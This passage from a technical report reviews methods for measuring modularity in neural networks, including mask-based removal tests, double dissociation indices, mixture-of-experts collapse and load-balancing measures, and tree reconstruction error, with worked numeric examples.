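| Feedforward | Addition, multiplication | 100 / 0 | 13 / 69 | 1 / 100 | 20 / 17 |
| LSTM | Addition, multiplication | 100 / 3 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 100 | 1 / 2 |
| Feedforward | a + b, c + d | 100 / 1 | 20 / 94 | 1 / 100 | 92 / 21 |
| LSTM | a + b, c + d | 100 / 1 | 2 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 99 / 2 |

Addition and multiplication show some specialisation, because the weights sufficient for one operation are almost useless for the other. With only its addition weights, the feedforward network tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. But the separation is incomplete, since removing the multiplication weights reduced accuracy on both operations to 20% or less in both networks. The two masks overlap, especially in the input and output layers, so inverting one mask also removes the shared weights.

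In the double-addition task, the networks learned addition twice instead of reusing one adder for both pairs. After the weights for a + b were removed, accuracy on c + d stayed at 94% in the feedforward network and 100% in the LSTM. If the pairs had shared an adder, removing those weights would have ruined c + d too. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, and an LSTM that received the pairs in turn gave nearly the same results, so the need to compute both sums at once doesn't explain the duplication.

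Each sum has its own input weights, so deleting those would stop one sum and spare the other even if both used the same adder. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the inverted mask on the hidden layers only. The LSTM scored 16% on the pair whose weights they removed and 97% on the other, and the feedforward network scored 7% and 62%. The hidden layers therefore contained largely separate adders too. To confirm that their method can detect sharing, the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the input to the hidden layers no longer distinguished the pairs. The two masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

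The experiments show that the networks develop specialised parts but don't reuse them. Whether two computations share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on whether they are the same computation. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing. To use one adder twice, a network must deliver c and d to it in the same form as a and b, then send the answer somewhere else. Ordinary weights transform a signal as they pass it on, and it is hard to train weights that leave it unchanged.

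### Separate weights for familiar rules

Lack of reuse also affects tasks that require a general rule. SCAN is a set of written commands that a network translates into action words, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. Networks that see "jump" only on its own during training, but see other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice", usually fail on "jump twice". They may have a general rule for "twice" but not represent "jump" in a form the rule can apply to, or they may have no general rule.

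To distinguish these explanations, Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, on every kind of command, so both networks could carry out "jump twice". They then trained a mask on the restricted set, where "jump" appears only on its own, and tested the masked network on the missing combinations. The restricted set still illustrates every rule, so if the network had learned general rules, the mask should have kept the weights needed to apply them. But accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask removed almost half of the output weights for JUMP, which suggests that the network used different weights to produce JUMP within combinations than on its own.

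The size penalty weakens this evidence somewhat, because even a network with a general rule may need fewer weights to produce JUMP for a one-word command than to produce it among other actions. The masked networks also did much better than networks trained only on the restricted set, so some of what they had learned was general. The same pattern appeared in a transformer trained on school mathematics, where masks learned on easy problems removed weights needed for harder problems of the same type.

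### Removing one half of a two-part rule

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, applied a similar mask method to tasks that combine two conditions. In one task, the network received four images, each showing two shapes. In three, one shape was inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick the image that broke this rule. It could solve the task by checking the two conditions separately or by comparing each image with a single stored prototype.

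The researchers trained a mask to select a subnetwork for the "inside" condition alone. They then tested the subnetwork and the rest of the network, each on two sets of problems. The odd image failed only the "inside" condition in one set and only the "touching" condition in the other. If the network checks the conditions separately, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" problems, and the rest of the network should do better on the "touching" problems. If the network uses a single prototype, neither part should do better on one set than the other.

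Two image networks and a small language model mostly showed the pattern expected of separate conditions. The language tasks used grammatical agreement, with conditions such as a singular subject and a singular verb. Results were mixed, for example, in one image network trained on a rule about the number of shapes and whether they touched. The evidence for a separate "touching" part was strong, but the "number" condition seemed more spread out.

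Pretraining on text made the language model's parts more consistently separable, but pretraining the image network had no clear effect. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the language model started from published pretrained weights, while the image network was pretrained only on the experiment's own images.

Lepori and colleagues call this property structural compositionality. Under this report's definitions it is functional modularity, because the test shows that two conditions can fail separately but doesn't show that the network can combine them in new ways. Lepori and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is weak evidence of structure. For example, a system with separate representations of colour and shape might still call a blue circle red if it had learned to expect very few blue objects. They leave open whether structural compositionality guarantees any success on new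 combinations.

### Parts that no single neuron contains

All of these tests remove individual weights, but a network's parts can also be directions in the space of activity, as in the spread-parts agent. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) extended the removal test to such parts in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*.

They take the activity h of a layer and multiply it by a matrix Q, which gives new coordinates z = Qh. They divide these coordinates into three blocks, one for function A, one for function B and a residual for everything else. Restrictions on Q define three levels of modularity, each of which includes the one before:

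- Unit-level modularity: Q only reorders the neurons, so each function must have its own neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity: Q may rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- Linear modularity: Q may be any invertible matrix within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

The spread-parts agent is modular at the orthogonal level. Its six patterns are at right angles to each other, so a rotation can give each pattern its own coordinate. After this rotation, removing the three action coordinates stops the arm and leaves the grip unchanged. Removing the three food coordinates does the reverse.

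A smaller example shows when a rotation is not enough. Suppose one neuron carries the sum of speed and grip and another carries only the grip, so that "slice carrot" gives (38, 8). Later layers recover the speed by subtracting the second signal from the first. Removing the grip without changing the speed requires deleting the direction (1, 1), and removing the speed without changing the grip requires deleting (1, 0). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can assign them to different coordinates. The linear map z = (h₁ − h₂, h₂) gives (30, 8) and separates the functions completely. Setting its first coordinate to zero and mapping back gives (8, 8), from which later layers calculate a speed of 0 and a grip of 8.

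To find Q in a trained recurrent network, Saha and colleagues train it together with two simple readouts. One must perform task A using only the first block of coordinates, and the other must perform task B using only the second. For the removal test, they run the original network on new trials. At every time step they apply Q, set one block to zero and use the inverse of Q to return to the original neurons. They score the result with the double dissociation index:

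DDI = max(0, min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂))

S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when its own block is removed. C₁ and C₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when the other task's block is removed. The index is positive only if the smaller of S₁ and S₂ exceeds the larger of C₁ and C₂.

For example, Saha and colleagues trained ten networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The table shows their average accuracies after removals with a linear map.

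| Block removed | Motion accuracy (%) | Colour accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314, and the unintended drops are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. For comparison, a removal that erased all the relevant information would lower accuracy by only about 0.37, because guessing gives 50% on this task. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave an index near zero in these networks. The last row shows that the residual also contributes to both tasks.

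Applying the same formula to the accuracies of Csordás and colleagues shows how unusual the earlier arithmetic results are. Two copies of one function were much easier to remove separately than two different functions. For double addition, the formula gives 0.71 in the feedforward network and 0.97 in the LSTM. For addition and multiplication, it gives only 0.03 and 0, respectively.

The most important results of Saha and colleagues concern networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks at once. They report that Yang and colleagues found in 2019 that the activation function, which converts a unit's summed input into its output, affects whether such networks have specialised units. Networks with the softplus function, whose output is always positive and has no upper limit, contained clusters of units for different tasks. Networks with the tanh function, whose output levels off at −1 and 1, did not,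 and Yang and colleagues concluded that these networks lacked modular structure. In 2024, Driscoll and colleagues proposed that these networks do have functional structure, but that it doesn't correspond to individual units.

Saha and colleagues tested two tasks that share no computation. One is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger.

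| Level of removal | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Blocks after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Blocks after a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Yang's measurement still stands, because Saha and colleagues reproduced it. In the softplus networks, 74% of units varied mainly with one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. But we can no longer infer from finding few specialised units that a network has no modules. The results support Driscoll's proposal, although the tanh networks are still less separable than the softplus networks, even when the softplus networks are separated by units alone.

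Whether a network counts as modular also depends on which pair of tasks the evaluator compares. When the second task used much of the same computation as the first, the linear index never rose above about 0.05 in either kind of network.

Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. They tested those blocks by checking which images or sentences had similar coordinates, without removing anything. This shows how the models represent these properties, but not whether their behaviour depends on those blocks. For example, in the networks that reported motion or colour, one direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

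### Sparsity penalties and recombined parts

Instead of using a rotation or linear map to reveal hidden parts, researchers can try to train a network so that each function has its own weights from the start. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tried this in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks* by penalising large weights. They trained a network with three hidden layers to compute five functions of two binary numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each function had its own output units.

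A penalty on the absolute value of each weight can drive useless weights to zero, because it pushes just as hard on a small weight as on a large one. A penalty on the square of each weight pushes less as the weight shrinks, so many small weights remain.

To find the weights behind each function, the researchers set one weight to zero at a time and measured how much each function's output changed. For each function, they kept only the roughly one quarter of weights in every layer that affected it most, then tested the resulting subnetwork on all five functions. Each subnetwork preserved most of the accuracy on its own function and did worse on the others. The same pattern appeared with logical rules and pictures of digits, and in a small transformer. The absolute-value penalty gave smaller and more accurate subnetworks than the squared penalty.

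Shi and colleagues summarise specialisation with a score M. For each selected weight, let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of its effect that fall on the five functions, after an adjustment for the size of each output. The concentration of that weight is

z = (p₁² + … + p₅² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

The value of z is 1 if the weight affects only one function and 0 if it affects all five equally. If its effect is split evenly between two functions, z is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.375. M is the average of z, with weights that have larger effects counting for more.

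Without a penalty, the median M at the end of training was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers, from first to last. A mild penalty raised the median to 0.44 in the second layer and 0.48 in the third. With a penalty five times as strong, the last layer reached 0.88, while the first remained only weakly specialised. The early layers may specialise less because they extract features all five functions need. The separate outputs probably also make later layers more specialised, since a weight close to them can easily affect just one function.

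The researchers then connected the extracted parts by hand, without any retraining. They passed a and b through the addition subnetwork, rounded its output to binary digits and fed the result into the multiplication subnetwork along with a. For a = 3 and b = 5, this route gives 8 and then 24. A second route computed a² and ab in parallel and then added them, which gives 9 + 15 = 24. At the two highest penalty strengths, both routes computed a(a + b) at least as accurately as the full network.

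This is good evidence that the parts can work outside their original setting, but weaker evidence of composition, because the researchers supplied the rule for connecting the parts, as with the kitchen agent whose switchboard needed a separate entry for each command. The function a(a + b) was also one of the five training tasks, although the combined parts did not use the weights selected for it. Recombination also worked without a penalty, with much larger subnetworks, so it doesn't require compact modules.

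### How a removal test can mislead

Training a mask can produce a subnetwork that the full network does not use. Csordás and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues in which masks made networks with random weights perform well above chance. The weights had not been trained, so their performance came from training the masks. As a control, Csordás and colleagues masked about half of a network and left the other half intact. If the mask had created a new way of computing the function, the two halves would probably not have worked together, but accuracy dropped only slightly in almost every case. Inverting the mask to remove the subnetwork, as Lepori and colleagues also did, provides a second check, because removing a subnetwork that the full network does not use should do little harm.

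However, if removing a part does no harm, that doesn't prove the part was unused, since another part may be able to do the same job. In another version of the double-addition test, Csordás and colleagues left the input and output layers unmasked and removed only the hidden weights for one pair. Accuracy stayed at around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose hidden weights were removed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one weight at a time can miss such redundancy. They also tested their subnetworks with the rest of the network removed, which shows that a part is sufficient but not that the full network depends on it.

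Removal can also create abnormal activity. The signal of the first neuron in the spread-parts agent never varies, so it carries no information about the command. Setting the neuron to zero still slows the arm in every command. Replacing the signal with its average changes nothing, because the average is the same constant value. An evaluator who used only zeros would wrongly conclude that the neuron helps to distinguish the commands.

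To control for the choice of replacement value, the test can be repeated with other values. The mask studies and Saha and colleagues set the removed parts to zero. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three replacements in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a large language model: zero, the neuron's average value, and the neuron's value on an alternative input. With all three, removing a domain's own neurons lowered accuracy in that domain more than removing other domains' neurons did. The study also checked this result against 10,000 random reassignments of tasks to domains. The value from an alternative input caused the largest drops, as expected, because it gives the network misleading information instead of none. The sizes of drops can therefore be compared only between removals that use the same kind of replacement.

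A sufficiently general linear map might separate almost any two functions. A higher index at the linear level is weak evidence on its own, because the search for a linear map starts from the best rotation and has more freedom. Saha and colleagues ran two controls on the networks that reported motion or colour. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the learned ones gave an average index of 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01, compared with 0.26 for maps trained on the real answers. They also tried to separate the exact content of an image from its category, which should be impossible because the content determines the category. The method found no double dissociation.

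Every method has a threshold or setting that affects how modular the network looks. If the mask penalty is too weak, masks keep unnecessary weights and seem to overlap more than they should, and if it is too strong, they lose essential weights. Csordás and colleagues chose the penalty by training a mask on the whole task, raising the penalty until accuracy began to fall, then lowering it slightly. They also varied the penalty and the size of the network, and found that networks too small for their task share more weights. Saha and colleagues varied the size of the blocks in the motion-and-colour networks and found that the index levelled off at about 15 to 20 dimensions.

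Shi and colleagues varied the training penalty but kept the selection cutoff at the top quarter. Each "module" in networks trained without a penalty therefore contained about a quarter of the weights, which reflects the cutoff more than the network. Lepori and colleagues chose the mask settings that gave the largest difference between the two conditions on validation data, so their results are closer to a best case than an average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the settings using the whole task, as Csordás and colleagues did, before looking for a dissociation.

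## Measuring how built-in modules divide the work

When designers build a network from separate blocks, the evaluator already knows what the modules are but still has to find out whether they do different jobs.

The usual design is a mixture of experts, in which each built-in module is called an expert. For every input, a router gives each module m a weight pₘ, and the weights add up to 1. If ŷₘ is the output of module m, the network's output is

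ŷ = p₁ŷ₁ + p₂ŷ₂ + … + p_M ŷ_M

Many large language models use a sparse version, which runs only the few experts with the highest weights. This lets designers add parameters without adding much computation per token (a word or word fragment).

The formula does not assign the modules separate jobs. A kitchen robot with three identical modules could weight them equally for every command and behave as if it had only one. It could also collapse, sending every command to the same module. Collapse tends to reinforce itself because, as *LAR-MoE* (2026) explains for robot policies, the experts that the router selects most often receive the most training, which makes the router select them even more. To prevent this, *LAR-MoE* trains the router before the experts.

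### Five measures of collapse and specialisation

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) proposed five measures for networks trained on data with known rules. Each example follows one of R rules, and the network has R modules. p(m) is the average weight of module m over all the data, and p(m | r) is its average weight on examples of rule r. Lower scores are better on every measure, and a network that gives each rule its own module scores 0 on all of them.

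- Average collapse measures how far modules fall short of an equal share of the work: C_A = R/(R − 1) × sum over m of max(0, 1/R − p(m)).
- Worst collapse considers only the least used module: C_W = 1 − R × min p(m).
- Alignment is the distance from the table of values p(m | r) to the nearest table that assigns one module to each rule: S_d = min over P of d(A, P). Here A is the network's table, P is any one-to-one assignment, and d is a normalised sum of absolute differences.
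- Inverse mutual information measures how little the rule reveals about the module: S_IMI = 1 − I(m; r)/log R.
- Adaptation measures whether the use of modules follows changes in how common the rules are: S_A = average of the sum over i of |p(r̂ᵢ) − q(m̂ᵢ)|. Here p holds the new shares of the rules and q the resulting shares of the modules, both sorted from smallest to largest. The average covers many random choices of p.

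Suppose the kitchen robot has learned a fourth action, peeling, and all four actions are equally common. Module 1 handles washing, module 2 handles slicing, module 3 is never active, and module 4 handles both frying and peeling. The average weights are 1/4, 1/4, 0 and 1/2.

Only module 3 has less than an equal share. It falls short by 1/4, so average collapse is 4/3 × 1/4 = 1/3. Worst collapse is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1. The nearest one-to-one assignment moves frying or peeling to module 3, which changes two entries of the table by 1 each, so the distance is 2 before normalisation. The action fully determines the module, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the module choice, 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5 bits. Four separate modules would give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so inverse mutual information is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25.

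To measure adaptation, suppose the four actions now make up 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the commands. The modules' shares become 10%, 20%, 0% and 70%. After sorting, the differences are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. The score is 0.25 when averaged over all possible mixes of the four actions, each equally likely.

The table compares this case with three others. In even routing, each module has a weight of 1/4 for every action, which is also the average under random routing.

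| Measure | One module per action | One module unused | Even routing | One module does everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average collapse | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst collapse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alignment, before normalisation | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Inverse mutual information | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Adaptation | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Routing that spreads every task evenly across the modules gets a perfect score on both collapse measures, although the modules don't divide the work at all. Alignment and inverse mutual information detect this failure, but they give the same score when one module does everything. An evaluator therefore needs at least one collapse measure and either alignment or inverse mutual information. Worst collapse doesn't show how many modules are idle, because it is 1 whether one module is idle or three are.

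All five measures depend only on the router's weights. In the networks of Mittal and colleagues, every module receives the whole input, including the rule, so four identical modules behind a perfect router would still score 0 on all five. A removal test could also be misleading, because removing the module that the router uses for washing stops the washing even if the other three modules could do it equally well. One way to check is to send washing commands to the slicing module and see whether it can carry them out.

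*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models. It defines routing specialisation by the kinds of token an expert receives, and functional specialisation by the kinds of token its output makes more likely. It scores both relative to the average for the expert's layer.

### Perfect routing against learned routing

Mittal and colleagues used these measures to test whether modular networks perform well because they specialise. In their simplest task, the input is two random numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a rule c. The correct output is α꜀x₁ + β꜀x₂, so each rule is a different weighted sum. In other tasks, designed for attention and recurrent networks, the rule can change from one position in a sequence to the next.

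They compared four designs. The last column shows how often each design performed best of the four.

| Design | What sets the module weights | Ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | There are no modules | 10.8 |
| Modular | A learned function of the whole input | 7.3 |
| Modular-op | A learned function of the rule alone | 20.5 |
| GT-Modular (perfect routing) | A fixed assignment of one module to each rule | 61.4 |

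The researchers trained about 20,000 models, with 2 to 32 rules and five network sizes. For each setting, they created five random sets of rules and trained five networks on each. In direct comparisons, the modular network with ordinary learned routing beat the monolithic one 59.6% of the time.

The monolithic network still ranked first more often than the ordinary modular one, probably because monolithic networks did comparatively well when there were few rules. With many rules, an ordinary modular network could beat the monolithic one but rank below a network with better routing.

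The three modular designs have the same kind of modules and differ only in how they set the weights. The large advantage of perfect routing therefore comes from how the network uses its modules, and having modules brings a much smaller benefit. Expressive power doesn't explain the difference, because a monolithic network with enough capacity can compute everything the modular designs can. The ordinary modular network can also represent perfect routing, but it doesn't learn to do so in training.

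The collapse and specialisation scores support this reading. Both learned routers specialised more than random routing but far less than perfect routing, and both collapse and poor specialisation worsened as the number of rules grew. Giving the router only the rule, so that x₁ and x₂ could not affect its choice, reduced collapse but improved specialisation only marginally.

The rankings show how often each network won but not by how much, and the ordinary modular network often won by a small margin. Perfect routing requires someone to know the rules in advance. The out-of-distribution tests used inputs with a larger spread or longer sequences, so they don't show whether specialised modules help with new combinations. Every training step used fresh data, so the experiment could not show whether modules help when data are scarce.

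### Load balancing

The standard defence against collapse is a load-balancing penalty. For E experts, it is

L = E × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_E P_E)

where fᵢ is the share of inputs that expert i receives and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. In the kitchen example with one unused module, the router is always certain, so f and P are equal and the penalty is 4 × (1/16 + 1/16 + 0 + 1/4) = 1.5. It falls to 1 when all four modules do equal shares of the work. But it is 1 for even routing as well as for perfect routing, so the penalty prevents collapse without encouraging specialisation. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) likewise objects that balance misses the ordinary meaning of specialisation, which is that an expert is active only when the concepts it specialises in are present.

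Load balancing can even prevent specialisation if its penalty covers too few examples. If a training step contains only washing commands, a penalty calculated on that step alone pushes the router to spread washing across all the modules. Each module can handle one action and still do an equal share of the work overall when the penalty covers many steps with different actions.

*MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in small language models. The models were trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so that most tokens had a clear correct group. Each model had 32 experts and used four for each token, which allowed four experts per language. The researchers measured specialisation by routing purity, which is the share of each expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. Expert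 utilisation is the sum of min(fᵢ, 1/E), where fᵢ is again the share of tokens that expert i receives. Utilisation is average collapse in another form, because C_A = E/(E − 1) × (1 − utilisation). In the kitchen example, utilisation is 0.75, which again gives a collapse of 1/3.

Across 98 configurations, the number of text sequences over which the penalty applied mattered more than the choice of balancing method. When the penalty covered one sequence at a time, weakening it increased purity but reduced utilisation. Models could achieve much higher purity and utilisation when it covered up to 64 sequences, and models with a better combination of the two also predicted text better.

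Falke and colleagues then trained models 35 times larger on ordinary text. Utilisation was about 0.96 in all of them, and wider balancing again improved prediction. They attribute the gain to better specialisation, but here they infer this from the scores, because ordinary text has no known division into groups. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) notes that recent models such as Qwen3 balance over the entire training batch, while DeepSeek-V3 adjusts the router without a penalty.

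Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical explanation for why narrow balancing does harm. They write each input's internal representation as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is what all the inputs in a batch share and ξᵢ is what distinguishes input i. They prove that a router that nearly minimises a simplified balancing penalty must ignore μ when choosing experts. In a batch of washing commands, μ includes the information that the action is washing, which a specialised router would need.

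More specialisation is not always better, though. Falke and colleagues also built a reference router that sent tokens to experts by language. It performed best when it applied this rule to only about half of the tokens and let the model learn where to send the rest. Applying the rule to every token gave worse results than learned routing, probably because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language.

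The divisions that models learn may also be hard to recognise. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 features of a language model's internal activity that best predicted when the router would select a given expert, and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all its features in one group. In two models, the average was about 11 groups, compared with about 17 for random features. The experts' features were therefore related to some extent, but they covered several unrelated subjects. An evaluator who tested only for broad subjects could conclude that such an expert is unspecialised, even though its selection is partly predictable.

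### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, induced specialisation without a separate router. They divided one layer of an image classifier into four groups of neurons and, for each image, kept only the most active group on. They added two terms to the training objective, neither of which uses the image's label. The first rewards a clear winner for each image, and the second rewards equal use of the groups across a batch. Spreading each image's activity evenly across the groups would satisfy the second term but not the first.

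The mutual information between an image's class and its winning group, a direct measure of specialisation, was 0.649 nats, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network whose neurons were divided in the same way. The maximum for four groups is ln 4, or 1.386, so the inverse scores (one minus the fraction of the maximum) are about 0.53 and 0.97. The specialised network was no more accurate, scoring 57.8%, slightly below the ordinary network's 58.8%. The method had a clearer advantage over a learned router with 16 groups, reaching 56.8% accuracy against 51.0%.

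The removal tests are less conclusive. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often on its images, then removed one group at a time. In the layer described above, accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points more on a group's own classes than on the others. But the gap was 10.6 points in the ordinary network, perhaps because removing the most active neurons for a class harms that class in any network. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in the ordinary network, which is better evidence that the competition created separate functions.

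In a control experiment, all the groups stayed active during training. Which group was strongest still depended on the image's class, but accuracy fell when the researchers left only that group on after training. The groups had specialised but still relied on each other, so high mutual information doesn't show that a module can work alone.

### Experts in robot policies

In robotics, better performance is often the main evidence that experts have specialised. Relying on it is risky, as results from a walking controller for a humanoid robot show. *CMoE* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy without experts, a plain mixture of five experts, and the paper's own method. The table gives simulated success rates on four of the eight test terrains.

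| Terrain | No experts (%) | Plain mixture (%) | CMoE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 48.1 | 79.8 | 88.6 |
| Stairs down | 48.3 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Gaps | 22.1 | 81.8 | 97.4 |
| Slopes | 96.6 | 95.7 | 99.1 |

The plain mixture beat the policy without experts on six of the eight terrains, even though that policy had as many parameters as CMoE. But the plain mixture's expert weights barely changed between terrains, so specialisation by terrain can't explain its success. Mixtures may help in other ways. For example, *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings* (2024) found that they reduced the share of dormant neurons in reinforcement learning agents, which suggests that the agents remained better able to learn.

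CMoE adds a training objective that makes the expert weights similar within one stretch of terrain and different between stretches. Expert 1 then became active where the ground rose and Expert 2 where it fell. When Ma and colleagues removed Expert 1, the robot stumbled going up stairs but could still walk down them. This is direct evidence of specialisation, although a double dissociation would also require that removing another expert stops the robot from going down stairs but not up. CMoE's higher success rates than the plain mixture of experts are weaker evidence, because CMoE also adds a terrain encoder.

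In *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on nine household and desk tasks. Their method, Di-BM, learns which observations suit each expert and trains that expert mainly on them. With Di-BM, the arm succeeded in 86% of real-world trials, compared with 58% for a load-balanced mixture and 70% when people assigned the experts by task. Plots of the router's choices showed experts handling particular phases of several tasks, such as moving the gripper at the start.

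A further test suggests that this division was only partial, since each expert could often complete the tasks without the others. When the researchers ran the policy with one expert at a time on three tasks, the average success rate ranged from 47% to 70%, compared with 87% for the full policy.

Di-BM also showed a failure that the collapse measures could miss. When the term that makes the experts cover all observations was too weak, every expert avoided the hard ones, and success in simulation fell from 76% to 23%. The router must still choose an expert for each hard observation, so the experts' shares of the work could look balanced even though none had learned what to do with those observations.

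Other robot studies provide more limited evidence. *Semantically Structured Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Robotic Manipulation* (2026) averages each expert's activation for each skill and presents the averages as qualitative evidence of specialisation. An evaluator could calculate mutual information from them. *Learning Multi-Modal Trajectory Policies for Data-Efficient Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measures how evenly the experts share the load, which tests for collapse but not specialisation. In *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026), success on one set of tasks fell from 93% to 90% without load balancing. The paper attributes the three-point drop to collapse, but it could have other causes.

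The design of the router can make specialisation easier to test. *Emergent Compositional Skills in Mixture-of-Experts VLAs* (2026) describes a robot policy that selects its experts once for each short sequence of actions and uses the same selection in every layer. Each expert is then a complete path through the action network, so an evaluator can test it as a candidate skill. If a network instead selects experts separately in each layer, expert 1 in one layer may be unrelated to expert 1 in the next.

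### Synchrony between modules

Modules that work together on the same input need to exchange information, but Béna and Goodman's experiments showed that too much exchange can weaken specialisation. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) tested a way to restrict this exchange. They borrowed it from neuroscience, where some researchers propose that groups of neurons communicate best when their rhythms align.

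Their network, SyncNet, answers questions about images. Each module has its own weights and receives information mainly from one part of the image. It also has a phase, a direction z that changes as the network works. If mⱼ is the message from module j, then module k receives

rₖ = (1/M) × sum over j ≠ k of mⱼ⟨zⱼ, zₖ⟩

where M is the number of other modules and ⟨zⱼ, zₖ⟩ measures how well the two phases align. A message arrives at full strength if the phases match, not at all if they are at right angles, and with its sign reversed if they are opposite.

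In the main test, the network judged whether two objects stood in a given spatial relation, such as one being left of the other. In the hardest version, each object in the first position appeared with only one partner during training. Guessing would get 50% of the questions about new pairs right. SyncNet got 72.9% right, 5.1 percentage points more than the next best model.

Willems and colleagues attribute SyncNet's benefit to its division into modules, and synchrony itself is probably not the reason. A trained SyncNet does depend on its phases, since fixing them reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. But when they trained new versions in which the modules' content determined which modules communicated, accuracy was 70.2% and 72.5%, within the variation between training runs. A version in which all the modules shared one set of recurrent weights scored 67.0%, although it also had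 fewer parameters.

The researchers only partly measured specialisation. When they changed which module received which part of the image, along with its phase, accuracy again fell to chance, so the modules are not interchangeable. But each module could still perform the same computation on its own part of the image, in a form that the others cannot use, much as the networks of Csordás and colleagues learned two separate adders.

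## Measuring whether representations are built from reusable parts

Removal tests and routing scores show which parts of a network contribute to a task, but not whether the network's representation of a combination, such as "red key", consists of its representations of "red" and "key". A representation is the list of activity values that a network produces for an input. Suppose an agent fetches coloured objects in a maze, and an evaluator records one layer's activity whenever the instruction is "red key". If the agent's representations are built from reusable parts, the evaluator should be able to predict that activity from what "red" and "key" contribute to the representations of other instructions.

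### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a score called tree reconstruction error (TRE). The evaluator supplies the structure of each input, such as (red, key), and chooses a composition function, which combines two codes into one, and a distance δ between codes. The method then searches for one vector per basic part, so that the composed vectors come as close as possible to the network's real codes f(x). The distance that remains is the score:

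TRE = minimum over the part vectors of (1/n) × sum over x of δ(f(x), composed code for x)

The "tree" in the name is the nested structure of an input, such as ((red, key), (blue, door)). The evaluator does not need a code for "red" alone, because the search finds one.

The table shows the codes of two hypothetical agents. The composition function is addition and the distance is ordinary straight-line distance.

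| Input | Agent A | Agent B | A best additive fit to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red key | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |
| Red door | (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (3, 6) |
| Blue key | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Blue door | (1, 5) | (1, 9) | (1, 8) |

For agent A, the vectors red = (3, 0), blue = (1, 0), key = (0, 1) and door = (0, 5) reproduce every code, so the TRE is 0. No four vectors do this for agent B. The fit in the table misses each of B's codes by 1, so the TRE is 1. With two colours and two objects, the TRE can be computed directly as the length of f(red key) − f(red door) − f(blue key) + f(blue door), divided by 4. Other fits for B are equally good, including one that puts the whole error of 4 on the blue door and one that puts it all on the red key. We can therefore tell from the TRE that B's codes aren't additive, but not which code is the exception.

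Addition ignores order, so it gives the same code to a red key beside a blue door and a blue key beside a red door, because the same four vectors go into both sums. For such cases Andreas multiplied the two codes being combined by separate matrices before adding them, and fitted the matrices along with the part vectors. But an unrestricted composition function could look up the right code for each pair, and then every agent whose inputs all have different descriptions would score a perfect 0, including the kitchen's routine agent. Evaluators therefore have to choose a restricted family of functions in advance. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), for example, measured language models' codes for phrases by fitting the best function from a chosen set.

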